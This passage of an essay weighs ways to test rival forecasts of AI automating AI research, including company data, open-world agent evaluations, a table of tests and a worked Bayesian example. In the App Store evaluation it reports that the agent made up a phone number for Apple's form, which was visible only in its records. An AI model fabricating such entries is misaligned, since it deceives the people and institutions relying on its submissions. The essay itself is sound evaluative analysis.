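Since then, each group has published its own measures. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast coding automation from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If AI makes engineers *u* times as fast, the group estimates how long *u* − 1 takes to double, then extrapolates until AI helps as much as an automated coder would. For example, a rise in *u* from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling, because *u* − 1 goes from 0.5 to 1. The next two doublings bring *u* to 3 and then 5.

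Kapoor and Narayanan have been testing AI agents on long, realistic projects. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduce a team of 17 researchers with "a range of expectations about the future of AI" in the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The team includes Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organise the CSET workshop, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team. The evidence that moved forecasts most in November came from METR, which belongs to neither group.

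### What AI companies could measure

Toner and colleagues list 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research. They mark three as both especially valuable and relatively easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the speed at which training techniques are improving, and reports from researchers at AI companies about their work. METR has since gathered some evidence on all three.

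Benchmarks could cover four increasingly difficult kinds of work: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and deciding the direction of a whole research programme. When the workshop report appeared in January 2026, its authors knew of no benchmarks for the last two. They suggest using the time AI takes to get from one level to the next to make a rough estimate of when it will reach the top. But there may be little evidence about the top level until shortly before AI can do everything.

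Information from inside the companies bears more directly on the question. A company could report how large a task its staff give to AI, how often people have to step in, or what share of improvements would justify naming AI as first author. It could also compare how much computing power it gives to experiments designed by AI and by people. Laying off junior engineers while hiring research scientists would suggest that the company expected to automate engineering first. But staffing changes slowly, so in a fast transition AI could take over people's work before the company changed its hiring.

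The most useful indicator for this dispute may be whether human researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do, as in the expanding pie model. If they did for several years, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the remaining work shrank instead, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their reasons for expecting a human bottleneck.

Both sides have already made predictions about one set of company data. In September, Anthropic published a chart showing the share of its research that AI had automated, at several levels. Patel, citing the same publication, reports that AI led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from the chart that AI could replace the whole research staff in late 2027. Narayanan expects no sudden break even if AI could do every task in most office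 jobs.

The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If AI's share of the work rose by another 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. If the odds (the share AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) kept growing as fast as they did from February to August, AI would lead over 90 per cent of the work by February 2027. Two data points can't show which curve is right, though a few more reports from Anthropic could.

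Even a share of 100 per cent might not settle the argument. Narayanan points to a "production-progress paradox" in science, in which individual researchers produce more while science as a whole slows by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse, because researchers who use similar models come to have similar ideas. On this view, true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so he could reasonably doubt a company's own measure of its progress. But if only hindsight can resolve that doubt, no early test could count against the thesis.

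### A breathing app and a ten-day wait

Outside researchers can run *open-world evaluations* without a company's private data. In these evaluations, described by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, an AI agent attempts long, messy, realistic tasks, and researchers judge it by reading records of what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate ability, because developers can train directly for any task precise enough to score automatically. Benchmarks can also understate ability, since an agent may fail only because a CAPTCHA blocks it.

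In their first test, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy (certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review) than in the programming. The agent took about 45 minutes to make and submit a breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent had lost track of login details it had been given. The agent also made up a phone number to enter in Apple's form, and this was evident only from its records. The app had a sound switch that did nothing. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

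This is useful as an early warning. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published, because agents might soon flood the store with apps. But the result could support either thesis. The agent took less than an hour to get through an unfamiliar institution's paperwork, which people might have expected to be a barrier. The institution then took ten days, and a better agent couldn't have shortened that wait.

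One success is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only one time in five could still pass a single trial. If the test is repeated later, a future agent may find the published account online. A test can warn that agents have crossed a threshold only if researchers set that threshold in advance, such as nine successes in ten fresh attempts at a similar task, with no avoidable help and for less than a person would charge. Kapoor and colleagues plan tests of AI research, AI governance, complex software and physical tasks. The physical tasks may bear most directly on the normal-technology thesis, because so many of the barriers it describes lie outside a computer.

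### How far would research skill carry over?

Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about whether AI good enough to automate AI research would also be good at most other things. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI needs less data to learn a new task as research becomes more automated. They also suggest tracking how useful training in simulations is in the real world and how well automated data collection works.

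A direct version would give several generations of one company's models the same unfamiliar job and record how many examples each needed to work as well as a competent new employee. The reader who responded to the joint statement asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor thought it extremely unlikely that AI could learn complex travel booking from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If the number of examples needed fell sharply from one generation to the next, the need for separate data in each field would look much less important. If models became far better at AI research while that number hardly changed, a company could automate its laboratory and still struggle to automate work in other fields.

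Measuring the lag between automated research and large effects outside AI companies would test the theses even more directly. But nobody can start measuring until a company has automated its research, and outsiders may not know when that happens. If a company kept its best models to itself, the lag could seem very short because the public learned of the automation late.

The table compares these tests. The timings are rough estimates.

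| Test | If rapid transformation is coming | If AI is a normal technology | When it could give an answer | Who holds the data | How each side could dispute the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of research as AI takes it over | It keeps accelerating as people do less | Narrow gains, then new obstacles | 2027 to 2029, if automation arrives on the *AI 2027* team's dates | AI companies | *Rapid:* a shortage of chips hid the acceleration. *Normal:* the company measured scores, which aren't the same as progress |
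| Work left for human researchers | It shrinks to almost nothing | It changes but doesn't run out | 2027 to 2029 | AI companies | *Rapid:* people stayed on out of caution. *Normal:* people still do essential work that nobody records |
| Open-world evaluations | Agents soon finish whole projects reliably in many fields | Agents manage some impressive projects but still need supervision | Weeks for one test, a year or two for a trend | Outside researchers, who can publish it | *Rapid:* the model was old or the budget too small. *Normal:* one success doesn't show reliability |
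| Transfer of research skill to other jobs | New models learn unfamiliar jobs from ever fewer examples | Each field still needs its own data and trials | First results within a year, a trend in two or three | AI companies have the models, employers have the jobs | *Rapid:* the test left out help that a new employee would get. *Normal:* the job was unusually tidy |
| Lag between automated research and outside effects | A few years at most | Decades | Only years after automation | AI companies for the start, governments and firms for the effects | *Rapid:* governments deliberately slowed things down. *Normal:* the first industries to change had unusually low barriers |

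### Making a result harder to explain away

Some of these disputes would be justified. For example, a model can fail because its budget was too small. But people usually raise such objections after seeing the result, when they know which ones would support their position.

Agreeing beforehand on what a test is meant to measure would prevent some of this disagreement. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who drafted the joint statement, spent about $20,000 having AI agents build a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile Linux, a widely used operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics saw something well below what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues blame this split on ambiguity about what the experiment was measuring. It was strong evidence that agents can work productively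 for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that they produce professional software.

A numerical threshold isn't enough unless people also agree on how to measure progress. Anthropic had set a threshold of twice the old rate, but METR's estimates from one public index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that rate, depending on the method. In a better test, the two sides would first agree on the data and the calculation, then write down how likely each result is if their view is right and what they would conclude from it. Even a few rough probabilities from Narayanan and Kapoor would help.

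Involving both sides in the design can also reveal explanations that one side would miss. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their known position on self-improvement could influence how they conduct the research. They recruited colleagues who didn't all share their views, and want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. Their co-authors disagree about why the agents did badly. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they committed to an early idea and couldn't use criticism to move past it. Giving the criticism to a fresh copy of the agent halfway through could help distinguish these explanations. If the fresh copy did much better, a lack of creativity would be the less likely explanation.

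Access to company data matters because evidence is weaker when outsiders cannot check its source. To take invented numbers, suppose a company's research pace has a 60 per cent chance of doubling if the rapid-transformation thesis is true and a 5 per cent chance if the normal-technology thesis is true. If outsiders knew the doubling was real, their belief in rapid transformation should rise from 50 to 92 per cent. But suppose they have only the company's report, and that a company without a doubling would still report one 20 per cent of the time, through error or wishful thinking. The chance of such a report is then 68 per cent under rapid transformation and 24 per cent under normal technology, so it should raise belief only to 74 per cent. If independent checks cut false reports to 2 per cent, belief should rise to about 90 per cent. Better access to the data can therefore matter as much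 as a more striking result.

Salvaggio notes that METR published its assessment of Anthropic shortly before the company's planned stock-market flotation, which Anthropic hoped would value it at $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence. Sceptics who can't see that evidence have a fair reason to discount the estimate, though this doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

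According to Toner and colleagues, the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and companies may prefer to release data that attract investors. Companies could give detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public. But Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies that now share information informally might give their lawyers more say over what they disclose. Better whistleblower protection would also help, since most existing laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company could automate its research in secret without breaking any law.

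### Answers before the outcome

Company data could show an acceleration before its effects reached the wider world, but perhaps not long before. If *AI 2027* is right, the transformation might already be well under way by the time there was a year of unmistakable data. Open-world evaluations give earlier warning of particular abilities, because they show what AI can do while it is still expensive and needs some help. They do less to settle which thesis is right, since both allow for very capable AI.

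Forecasters could also find out sooner exactly where they disagree. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions about whether AI-driven research would cause an explosion in capabilities. A future round could ask the panel and both sides of the debate to assume that a company fully automates its research in 2028, then forecast economic growth in 2030 and how long AI will need to learn an unfamiliar job that year. Their answers would commit each side to an interpretation before the event and supply the probabilities that the normal-technology thesis lacks, though they wouldn't be evidence about AI.

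The transfer test is probably the best way to get an early answer, because researchers could start it with existing models and the two theses imply different results. If a model learned many unfamiliar jobs from a handful of examples, that would weaken the case for one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main barriers years before economic statistics could, although courts, regulators and clinical trials would still take time. Repeated failures would be harder to interpret, because automated researchers might still discover a way for AI to learn from very little data, and the earlier failures would then be weak evidence about later models.
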